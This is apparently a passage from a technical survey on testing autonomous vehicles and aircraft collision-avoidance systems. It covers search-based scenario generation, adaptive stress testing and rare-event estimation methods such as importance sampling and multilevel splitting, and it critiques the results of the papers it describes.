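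A *feature map* does this during the search. The tester chooses two or more features and divides the range of each into intervals, which creates a grid of cells. Each cell stores the scenario that came closest to a failure. A new scenario replaces the stored one only if it scores worse for the car, and the search picks its parents from different cells. For the braking example, the map might look like this after a few hundred tests, with the smallest distance in each cell:

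| Trigger distance | Pedestrian at 0.5–1.2 m/s | 1.2–2.0 m/s | 2.0–3.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 3.1 m | 1.9 m | collision |
| 20–40 m | 2.2 m | collision | 0.4 m |
| 40–60 m | 5.0 m | not tested | 3.6 m |

The map shows one failure among runners and another among walkers, a near miss next to the runners' cell, and one untested combination. Further collisions in the runners' cell would not change the map.

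In 2021, Tahereh Zohdinasab, Vincenzo Riccio, Alessio Gambi and Paolo Tonella presented DeepHyperion, which builds such maps for learned systems. For handwritten digits, its features include brightness and slant. The map can distinguish failures only by the features the tester chose. If the detector misses pedestrians in dark coats, for example, a map of speeds and distances can put those failures in the same cell as collisions with other causes.

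A search can also encourage variety by pushing tests apart. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, did this for the starting positions of 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around a car in CARLA. Their tool, PtoP, first uses adaptive random testing to choose an arrangement unlike earlier ones. It then moves the most dangerous road users, which it calls particles, according to

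$$\Delta_i = \frac{\tau}{N}\sum_{j} K_{ij}\,\nabla h(x_j) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j} \nabla_{x_j} K_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is the position and direction of road user $i$ relative to the car, $\Delta_i$ is the direction to move it, $N$ is the number of particles, and $h$ is a surrogate model's prediction of danger. The weight $K_{ij}$ is close to 1 if particles $i$ and $j$ are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. The first term moves the particles towards greater predicted danger, and the second keeps them from gathering in one place. The constants $\tau$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two effects.

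After the start, a second program steers the road users towards a collision. Liang and colleagues kept this program the same and compared three ways of choosing the starting positions, with 400 simulations per map and four repetitions. The system under test was Apollo. The table shows the share of simulations in which it collided with something, crossed a solid line, ran a red light or stood still for more than 15 seconds without reason:

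| Map | PtoP | Evolutionary search | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 23.1% | 20.7% | 21.0% |
| Motorway | 18.3% | 14.4% | 15.2% |
| Countryside | 30.1% | 27.3% | 26.1% |
| City | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.1% |

PtoP had the highest average on every map, but its lead over random starting positions was only two to four percentage points. The difference was clearest on the motorway map (p = 0.004). On the small-town map, the paper's table of significance tests slightly favours random positions, even though PtoP's average is higher. The abstract's improvement of "up to 27.68%" is over a different baseline, which combines an evolutionary algorithm with reinforcement learning. In that comparison, the rate rose from 18.1% to 23.1%, or five percentage points.

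Evolutionary search did no better than random positions on two of the four maps, possibly because of its fitness functions. One recorded only whether a violation had occurred, and the other rewarded differences between scenarios, so neither rewarded a scenario for coming close to a violation. PtoP's surrogate, however, did learn from near misses. The comparison therefore doesn't show that moving particles is better than recombining scenarios when both have a graded score.

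The variety in PtoP's scenarios also seems to come mainly from adaptive random testing. The particles belong to one scenario, so pushing them apart spreads road users around the car but does not make scenarios differ from each other. When Liang and colleagues replaced adaptive random testing with random arrangements, the average difference between failing scenarios fell to the level seen with the evolutionary search.

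### Finding where correct behaviour ends

Engineers may learn more from the point at which a system starts to fail than from its worst failure. DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella presented in 2020, uses evolutionary search to find pairs of very similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not. For the braking system, a pair might be two scenarios in which the pedestrian walks at 1.38 and 1.40 m/s. The search looks for pairs whose two inputs are close to each other but far from the pairs already in its archive, so the archived pairs gradually trace the boundary of the failure region. The system is not ready for the road if this boundary runs through everyday conditions, but the failures may not matter if it lies far outside them.

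Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, located such boundaries for seven driving systems in CARLA. They varied one measured factor in fixed steps rather than searching adaptively. In one experiment, a car had to pass between two parked cars, and the gap shrank in 12 steps from 3.64 m to nothing. Each system had three runs at each width. The researchers measured how often it attempted the gap and, separately, how often it got through without contact, because the right decision at a blocked gap is to stop.

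The driving system TFv6 stopped attempting the gap at a width of about 2.82 m, almost exactly where it stopped passing cleanly. Two others, BridgeDrive and SimLingo, kept driving even when the gap was completely closed. CARLA's standard driving score would have hidden this difference. On the blocked widths, SimLingo averaged 52.2 points by pushing through the parked cars, while the systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A search using this score as its fitness function would have ranked the correct stops below SimLingo's collisions.

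If a system passes at every width above some limit and fails at every width below it, an adaptive search can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range, with about four tests instead of 12. But passes and failures are not always separated by a single limit. In another experiment, a vending machine and two bins extended further and further into an open road. TFv6 did not drive on in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing blocked its lane, yet it passed cleanly every time when the objects extended furthest. Halving the range would have missed most of this pattern.

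Results can also differ between identical runs. When Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same settings, they got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. A boundary in such a simulator is where a system fails half the time, so a search has to run scenarios near it more than once.

### Models that describe what they see

Evolutionary search can also test models that output text. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) tests models that take an image of a car's interior and report, for example, whether the driver is wearing a seat belt or whether a child seat faces backwards. The tool, ISU-Test, changes the driver, the luggage, the lighting and other features of a three-dimensional scene and renders each version as an image. Because the tool sets these features, the correct answers are known without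 human labelling.

One fitness function is the weighted share of 12 features that the model reports correctly. Phones, seat belts, luggage and children count for 0.10 each, and less important features such as the driver's mood for 0.05. A model that overlooks both the seat belt and the child scores 0.8. The other fitness function rewards scenes that differ from earlier ones. The table compares the share of failing scenes with that of random testing, first when any error counts as a failure and then at a score threshold of 0.8:

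| Model | Any error: search | Any error: random | Threshold 0.8: search | Threshold 0.8: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, cheaper version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |

These are 2025 models, so the failure rates may not apply to newer ones. Search had the largest advantage for serious failures, which random testing rarely found. But search did not find many more kinds of failure in this task. When the researchers grouped the failing images by similarity, both methods covered 95% to 100% of the groups for every model. When the models had to write free captions instead, search covered 86% of the groups for Gemini, and random testing covered 24%. Part of that difference may be because search found more failures.

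ISU-Test is offline testing, since the model's answer does not change anything in the car. Whether an error matters depends on what the car does with the answer. For the steering networks described earlier, offline and online results disagreed on roughly half of the scenarios.

The researchers also checked whether the results held outside the renderer. They rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real vehicle, with a doll as the baby, and gave photographs of them to the cheaper BMW prototype. For 89% of the features, the prototype was either right about both the rendered and the real image or wrong about both. The other 11% averages about 1.3 of the 12 features per scene. A single error makes a scene fail, so many scenes could still have passed in one version and failed in the other, and the 89% doesn't measure how many failures recurred in the real car.

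More realistic pictures might narrow this gap, but in preliminary trials Sorokin and Friedl found that image-generating models changed too much, moving the driver's arms or shifting the camera to the side. If an edit removes a phone from the driver's hand, the stored answer becomes wrong, and a correct report from the model being tested counts as a failure.

Language models can also write driving scenarios. TARGET (2023) uses one to turn traffic rules into tests. Liang and colleagues ran TARGET and PtoP for six hours each on Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, and counted collisions, lane departures and unexplained stops. PtoP found 91 violations on average and TARGET about 41. Counting violations favours a search that looks for as many as possible, whereas TARGET derives its tests from traffic rules.

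## Simulator experiments that look for the most likely failure

The evolutionary searches score a scenario by how close it comes to a failure, not by how likely the scenario is. *Adaptive stress testing* adds a probability model of the environment and looks for the failure that is most likely under that model. It builds the scenario as the simulation runs, choosing a *disturbance* at each moment, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or a change in a pedestrian's pace.

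### The problem and the reward

Let $s_t$ be the state of the simulation at step $t$, $x_t$ the disturbance at that step, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ its probability. Let $E$ be the set of states that count as failures. The search has to solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

The product assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect the largest total reward, can solve this problem with a suitable reward. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give a general form, which amounts to

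$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from a failure, such as the gap between car and pedestrian, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the penalty. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is the most probable.

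Suppose that a car approaches a pedestrian in three steps. At each step there is a 90% chance that nothing unusual happens, a 9% chance that glare hides the pedestrian from the camera, and a 1% chance that the pedestrian sprints towards the car. With $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 10$ per metre, four invented runs score as follows:

| Disturbances | Probability | Result | Sum of logarithms | Penalty | Total |
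|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, glare, nothing | 0.73% | collision | −4.9 | 0 | −4.9 |
| Nothing, sprint, sprint | 0.009% | collision | −9.3 | 0 | −9.3 |
| Glare, nothing, nothing | 7.3% | stops 1 m short | −2.6 | −110 | −112.6 |
| Nothing, nothing, nothing | 72.9% | stops 4 m short | −0.3 | −140 | −140.3 |

The collision caused by glare scores highest because it is 81 times as probable as the one caused by sprinting. The distance term helps before the search has found any collision, since it shows that glare at the first step brings the car closer to one. The constant $\alpha$ has to be large because, if the penalty were only the distance in metres, the run with one flash of glare would score −3.6, higher than either collision.

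### Two kinds of solver

*Monte Carlo tree search* stores the runs it has tried as a tree, in which each branch is a disturbance. It repeats four steps:

1. Start at the root and follow existing branches. At each fork, take the branch with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\ln N / n}$, where $Q$ is the average total reward after that branch, $n$ is the number of times the search has taken it, $N$ is the number of visits to the fork, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration.
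2. Add a new branch instead if the fork has few branches for its number of visits.
3. From the new branch, choose disturbances at random until the run ends.
4. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path.

The square root is larger for branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose $c = 100$ and the search has visited a fork 100 times. A branch with an average of −110 after 60 visits gets a value of −82, while one with an average of −130 after 10 visits gets −62, so the search tries the second branch next.

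The tree search does not need access to the simulator's internal state. It can choose *seeds*, the numbers that start a random-number generator, and the simulator then uses them to generate the disturbances. Repeating the same seeds recreates the same run. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so finding a good seed does not help the search choose which others to try.

*Deep reinforcement learning* replaces the tree with a neural network. In one version, the network takes the current positions and speeds and outputs the centre of a bell curve, from which the program draws the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, training raises the probability of disturbances that led to better totals than expected. Unlike a tree, which holds information only about sequences already tried, the network can apply what it has learned to situations that did not occur in earlier runs.

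### Near mid-air collisions

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. A failure was a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

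The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. The probability of each manoeuvre came from a statistical model built from radar records of US air traffic. The simulated pilots always followed the system's advice, responding five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones.

The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft, using 1,000 runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 25. An encounter counted as a failure if even one of its runs failed, so these results don't measure the risk of a collision. In a separate evaluation that Lee and colleagues cite, random simulation of a later prototype produced about one near mid-air collision in 5,700 encounters.

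In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had issued its advice but before the pilots responded. The aircraft told to climb was by then below the other and climbed towards it. In several encounters with three aircraft, the system coordinated them in pairs, and all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

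Lee and colleagues also gave random testing the same computing time as the tree search. Random testing found no near mid-air collisions at any budget they tried, while the tree search found more as its budget grew. The comparison is fair, but it does not show whether tree search would beat an evolutionary search or another adaptive method.

*Differential stress testing* looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Two simulators, one running the system under test and the other a baseline, start from the same encounter and use the same seeds. The reward favours a failure in the first simulator and a wide separation in the second, and adds the log-probabilities of both runs. An engineer can use this to check whether a new version has introduced failures that the old one avoided.

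Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for runs in which only ACAS X failed and 2,700 for runs in which only TCAS failed, keeping the ten best runs from each encounter. The first search found 28 such runs in ten encounters, and the second found 39 in 22 encounters. The number of encounters is the better measure because runs from the same encounter may be near copies. The lower count for ACAS X agrees with random simulations in which it reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%.

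ACAS X warns later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts. The ten encounters show what the overall rates cannot, that the later warning sometimes left too little time to respond during fast climbs or tight turns. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, who had to weigh these rare cases against the disadvantages of more frequent alerts.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

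In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crossing at about 40 km/h. The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The car used a safe-distance formula, not a learned model, and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

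The table compares tree search with deep reinforcement learning. A score closer to zero means a more likely collision:

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps per run | Tree search: score | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, close to the lane | 4.9 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, further back | 18,500 | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
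| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found more likely collisions in all three scenarios, but its speed advantage is less certain. Koren and colleagues report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but they had multiplied tree search's average by 100 to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in its results. Even with that multiplication, the claim does not hold for the second scenario. For a single run, deep learning used about a sixth as many steps as tree search in the first scenario and a sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second. The tree-search figures also count only the steps until the search found a collision.

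Each of these searches starts from one fixed arrangement of car and pedestrian. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) trained a single network for a range of starting positions and speeds. They gave it a memory of its earlier disturbances, so it no longer needed the simulator's internal state.

They divided the range into 32 cells and started the other solvers from the centre of each. Tree search found a collision in 21 cells, and separate networks of the earlier type found one in 29. The general network found collisions from 25 of the centres, but those collisions were more likely on average. When it could start anywhere in a cell, it found collisions in all 32, although that test allowed several attempts per cell. The most likely collision did not start from any of the centres, so a tester who searched only from those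 points would have missed it.

### Learned perception

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested a neural network that steers a small aircraft along a taxiway in a flight simulator. The network receives one image per second from a camera on the wing, reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. In 400 random runs without disturbances, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

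The disturbance was a change to the pixels, and a failure was a deviation of more than 10 m. Searching over 128 pixel values at every step would be impractical, so Julian and colleagues let the search choose only the maximum change per pixel and the direction in which to push the steering. A verification tool, which analyses the network mathematically, then calculated which image change within that limit would push the steering furthest in that direction. The tool needs the network's weights, so the method is not purely black-box.

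The search found no failure when each pixel could change by at most 2.7% of the brightness range. At 2.8%, it steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. Constantly pushing the aircraft to the left was enough to cause a failure at 4% but not at 3.5%, where the search succeeded by turning the aircraft right and then sharply left. When the researchers replaced the verification tool with the strongest of 5,000 random image changes at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m.

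The search also showed that the aircraft left the taxiway when it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, but stayed on it when it crossed elsewhere. Julian and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the same strategy from different starting points. Engineers could respond to this weakness by adding training images from these gaps, even if the exact pixel changes would never occur on a real taxiway.

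Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, used simulated rain as the disturbance for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They ran 123 driving scenes recorded in clear weather through a chain of three components that detect vehicles, track them and predict their paths. A physics-based program imitated rain by removing some of the measured points, shifting others and adding reflections from drops.

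A tracking failure meant that the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 m. A prediction failure meant that even the best of the five most confident predictions ended more than 15 m from the vehicle's true position. The researchers counted only failures that did not occur without the rain. The table shows the share of scenes in which each method found one:

| Failures sought | Rain | Adaptive stress testing | Random sampling |
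|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking or prediction | heavy (20–40 mm/h) | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Tracking or prediction | lighter (5–15 mm/h) | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Prediction only | lighter (5–15 mm/h) | 29.3% | 21.9% |

Random sampling did much better here than in the aircraft experiment, because failures in rain were far more common. An attack that deliberately removed the points most important to the detector found failures in 69.1% of scenes, but weather is much less likely to produce such a pattern of missing points.

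Delecki and colleagues also examined one vehicle with a simpler disturbance that could remove any of its lidar points with a probability of 10%. The search left the data unchanged for several steps, then removed 15 points from the front of the vehicle. The detector's estimate of the vehicle's heading was then wrong by almost 180°, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. A test of the detector on separate scans could have revealed the wrong heading, but not its effect on the predicted path.

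### Repeated and unavoidable collisions

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to keep returning the same kind of failure. In their test with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing, all 25 failures that the original reward produced involved a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had already stopped and could not have prevented the failure.

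To find more varied failures, the researchers changed the reward for a failure from zero to an amount that grew as the failure's path differed more from the paths of failures already found. With the same number of search iterations, the 25 failures now included four in which the car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which one car followed the other too closely. The pedestrian still caused the remaining 15, since a reward for different paths does not depend on who was at fault. The new reward also makes the search less suited to its original aim of finding the most likely failure, because an unusual failure can now rank above a more likely one.

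To find collisions that were the car's fault, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that define safe distances and the proper response when a situation becomes dangerous. They changed the reward so that a collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a chosen share of the run. They tested this change separately, with one car and one pedestrian. The car was blameless in most collisions found with the original reward, but with the new one it had responded improperly at some point in every collision, and for over a quarter of the run in most of them. In one, the car did not stop for a pedestrian in front of it because of sensor errors.

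Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, combined rules of this kind with evolutionary search. They trained a second car to cause collisions with a learned driving system on a simulated two-lane motorway. A collision is invalid if the second car cut in or braked too close to the tested car, or accelerated into it from behind. For two cars in the same lane, the required distance in metres is

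$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{10} + 0.2\,v_f + 5$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars in m/s. If both drive at 25 m/s, the distance is 10 m. If the leading car drives at only 20 m/s, it is 32.5 m.

The second car earns a bonus of 30 for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one. An evolutionary algorithm then replays the second car's successful manoeuvres from other starting positions, lanes and speeds, and the tested car responds anew each time. Training uses 3,000 of the 4,000 runs, and the evolutionary search uses the other 1,000.

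According to the paper's abstract, adding the evolutionary search produced 60% to 70% more distinct valid failures than using the whole budget for training. For one of the two systems tested, the increase was about 78%. The roughly 200 failures per system fell into about 12 groups, such as changing lanes into a neighbouring car or failing to brake for a slower one. An earlier reinforcement-learning method that rewarded every collision equally found fewer valid failures than a plain evolutionary search.

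That last comparison favours the new method, because Humeniuk and colleagues used the same validity rules to reward their tester and to count its successes. They did inspect representative failures from each group and judged that the tested car was at fault. But their experiment used only two vehicles in a two-dimensional simulator, and other researchers have failed to replicate the advantage of a different reinforcement-learning tester.

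The verdict also depends on the numbers in the rules. The safe distance of 10 m at 25 m/s is based on a reaction time of 0.2 seconds for the tested car. If the car needed one second to react, the safe distance would be 30 m, and a collision after another car cut in 20 m ahead would count as an invalid test instead of a fault of the tested car.

### What the likelihoods depend on

Dynasto's bonus for a valid collision does not depend on probability, so Dynasto finds failures that the car should have avoided but does not rank them by likelihood. Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by likelihood, but the ranking can be no more accurate than the model of disturbances.

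In the three-step example, the model treats each step as independent, so two steps of sprinting have a probability of 1% × 1%. But people who start running usually keep running. If a sprint continues with a probability of 90%, the collision caused by sprinting has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.81%. This makes it more likely than the collision caused by glare (0.73%), although the car's behavior has not changed.

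Lee and colleagues found an error of this kind in their own model. Some of their near mid-air collisions began with one aircraft suddenly climbing or diving towards another. The model overestimated how often this happens because it left out ACAS X's early traffic alerts, which make pilots less likely to manoeuvre this way.

In the taxiing experiment, the researchers assumed that the largest change to any pixel followed a bell curve, and they treated all image changes with the same largest change as equally likely. But if each of 128 pixels becomes either lighter or darker by a fixed amount, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible patterns. The verification tool picks the one that affects the steering most, which random noise would almost never produce. The likelihoods can therefore be used to rank sequences of these attacks, but not to estimate how often a real camera would cause a failure.

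Another problem with the crossing experiment is that its reward only approximates the pedestrian model. The model is a bell curve, so the log-probability falls with the square of a disturbance's size, but Koren and colleagues subtracted log(1 + size) at each step. Under the bell curve, four disturbances of size 1 are about 400 times as likely as a single jolt of size 4 followed by three undisturbed steps, yet the jolt gets the better reward, −1.6 against −2.8. The reward also penalizes small sensor errors too heavily, which explains part of the tree search's poor scores. With those errors set to zero, the tree search's score in the first scenario improves from −131 to −71, close to deep learning's −62.

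Even with a perfect model, the most likely sequence may not be typical. Suppose that a vehicle reflects 100 lidar points and each disappears with a probability of 10%. The most likely single result is that none disappears, but this happens only about three times in 100,000. Exactly ten points disappear 13% of the time, but that probability is divided among 17 trillion different patterns. A search for the most likely failure therefore tends to remove as few points as possible, even though real scans nearly always lose several.

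For the same reason, the probability of the most likely failure is not an upper limit on the total probability of failure. Koren and colleagues note that no other single failure can be more likely, provided that the search has found the most likely one, which they do not guarantee. But a thousand other failures, each half as likely, would together be 500 times as likely. To find the total probability, a tester has to add up the probabilities of all failures, which requires a different kind of sampling.

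## Experiments that estimate the probability of failure

As the example of walkers and runners showed, the share of tests that fail in a search is not a failure rate. In one campaign, an aircraft's runway detector missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, but its testers estimated that it would do so in only about 0.6% of images from ordinary approaches. *Importance sampling* allows this kind of correction by weighting each failure.

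### Weighting the failures

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in operation, and $q(x)$ its probability under the *proposal*, the distribution from which the tester draws. The estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}$$

If the proposal produces a scenario 100 times as often as real traffic does, each failure in that scenario counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing scenario that can occur in operation.

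Suppose a sensor error is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system fails whenever the error exceeds 4.75. The failure probability $p$ is then 1.02 in a million. Estimating $p$ by plain random sampling with $n$ runs gives a relative standard error of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$, so reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 million runs.

The tester can instead draw from a bell curve centred on 4.75, where half the runs fail. The weight of a run is then $e^{11.28-4.75x}$. Four draws might give:

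| Sensor error | Result | Contribution, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | pass | 0 |
| 4.6 | pass | 0 |
| 5.0 | failure | 3.84 |
| 5.5 | failure | 0.36 |

The average of the four runs is 1.05 in a million. An average of so few runs is this close only by luck, but about 540 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%, roughly 180,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

### Failures that the proposal never reaches

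Suppose the system also fails when the sensor error is below −4, which happens 31.7 times in a million. The true failure probability is then 32.7 in a million, but a proposal centred on 4.75 produces a value below −4 only about once in 10¹⁸ runs. The 540 runs will still give an estimate of about one in a million, with a standard error of 10%. This is 32 times too low, and one cannot tell this from the results. The formula is correct on average only because that one run in 10¹⁸ would have a weight of more than 14 trillion.

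Adding some plain random runs is a safeguard, but it takes about 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of hitting the second region.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) show in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* that a small standard error can be misleading. They simulated a car that must brake when the car it is following stops. Simulated camera images look unlike real ones, so they replaced the camera and detector with a *perception error model*. This small network predicts how likely the detector is to find an obstacle, given the obstacle's type, position and rotation and how much of it is hidden. They trained it on a real detector's results for 37,498 obstacles in photographs of traffic.

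They then compared two proposals. One made the detector miss the car ahead half the time, whatever the distance. The other learned to cause misses mainly when the cars were close enough for a miss to matter. The probabilities are averages over ten repetitions:

| Proposal | Crashes in 100 runs | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50% | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
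| Learned | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed proposal caused more crashes than the learned one and had a lower relative standard error (18% against 76%), but its estimate was lower by a factor of about 10³³. No reference value exists, because 10,000 plain simulations produced no crash. The learned proposal's higher estimate is more credible, because an estimate that is never negative and is correct on average has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the true value a thousandfold, but it can be far too low almost every time. With 1,000 runs, the fixed proposal's estimate rose to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which was still far too low.

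### Learning the proposal in stages

The ideal proposal would draw only failing scenarios, in proportion to their probability in operation. Every run would then have a weight equal to the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the answer, but the *cross-entropy method* approaches it in stages:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, which at first is the operating distribution, and score each run.
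2. Set a temporary limit that only the worst runs exceed, for example the worst 10%. If that limit would lie beyond the real failure limit, use the real one.
3. Refit the proposal to the runs beyond the limit, weighting each by $p(x)/q(x)$.
4. Return to the first step until the temporary limit has reached the real one.
5. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

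In the sensor example, with only the upper failure region and a fixed spread, the first limit is about 1.28. The runs beyond it have a mean of 1.75, which becomes the new centre. The next two limits are 3.04 and 4.60, which move the centre to 3.32 and then 4.80. The fourth batch uses the real limit of 4.75 and moves the centre to 4.94. With 1,000 runs per batch, learning takes 4,000 runs and the final estimate another 540. Plain sampling would need 180,000 times as many runs as the final estimate alone, but about 22,000 times as many when the learning runs are included.

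If the score treats only large positive errors as dangerous, the method moves away from the second failure region in the first round. Even with a better score, a single bell curve can't be centred on both regions. In 2024, Harrison Delecki and co-workers proposed using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, as a more flexible sampler. They trained it in stages to produce sequences closer and closer to failure. But $q(x)$ is difficult to calculate for a diffusion model, so the model is easier to use for collecting varied failures than for computing weights.

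*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to neural networks that drive a car. The car shared a simulated 2 km stretch of motorway with five other vehicles, driven by models learned from recordings of real traffic. The method could change the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, as well as 404 numbers that control how the other vehicles drive. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a limit.

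For a network that relied mainly on lidar, the table shows the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors. The 1.3 million plain runs serve as the reference:

| Limit | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
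| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The weighted estimates were clearly more precise than estimates from an equal number of plain runs only for the two rarest events. Three of the four weighted estimates were below the reference, and at a limit of 0.19 the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. The low estimates may be due to chance, or the proposal distribution may have undersampled some kinds of dangerous run.

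O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. But their table leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 batches of 5,000) they used to learn the proposal for the lidar network. With 600,000 runs, plain sampling would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at the rarest limit, half that of the weighted estimate. For this network, learning a proposal therefore took more computation than it saved.

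The researchers also tested a second network, which drove from camera images. Its simulations took about 15 times as long, so they used only 20,000 runs to learn the proposal, then 50,000 for the estimate. At the limit where dangerous runs were rarest, they estimated 59 ± 18 dangerous runs per million, compared with 113 ± 46 from 50,000 plain runs. The learned proposal gave the smaller standard error even after allowing for the extra runs. However, the researchers had no larger reference sample to check the estimates against, and the weighted estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four limits.

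### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* does not need a proposal. It breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. In the sensor example, one error in ten exceeds 1.28, one in ten of those exceeds 2.33, and so on through 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26 to 4.75. Six factors of about 0.1 multiply to one in a million. The method finds these levels as it goes:

1. Run a batch of scenarios from the operating distribution and find the level that the worst 10% exceed.
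2. Discard the other scenarios, and copy the survivors until the batch is back to its original size.
3. Change each copy slightly at random and run it. Reject any change that takes the scenario back below the level. If the changed scenario is less likely in operation than the old one, accept it only with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
4. Repeat the third step until the copies have spread out, then set the next level.
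5. On reaching the real failure limit, multiply the shares that survived at each level.

If the copies were independent, a relative error of 10% would take about 5,400 runs at each of the six levels, or 32,400 in total. In practice it takes more, because copies resemble their originals and the third step must run many times. Innes and Ramamoorthy consider the method well suited to long sequences of events but impractical for slow simulators. The method can follow several failure regions at once, but it loses a region if none of the early survivors leads there.

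### Learning from weaker versions of the system

The cross-entropy method and splitting both need a graded score. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) instead used pass-or-fail results from systems that learned by trial and error. Like the later tool Indago, its method trains a network on records from the systems' own training, when weaker versions failed more often. The network predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions.

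In these simulations, the same starting condition can lead to a failure in one run and a pass in the next, so the best proposal weights starting conditions by the square root of their failure probability. If one condition fails 1% of the time and an equally common one fails 0.01% of the time, the tester should simulate the first condition 10 times as often as the second. To do this, the method draws ordinary starting conditions, keeps each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and simulates only those it keeps.

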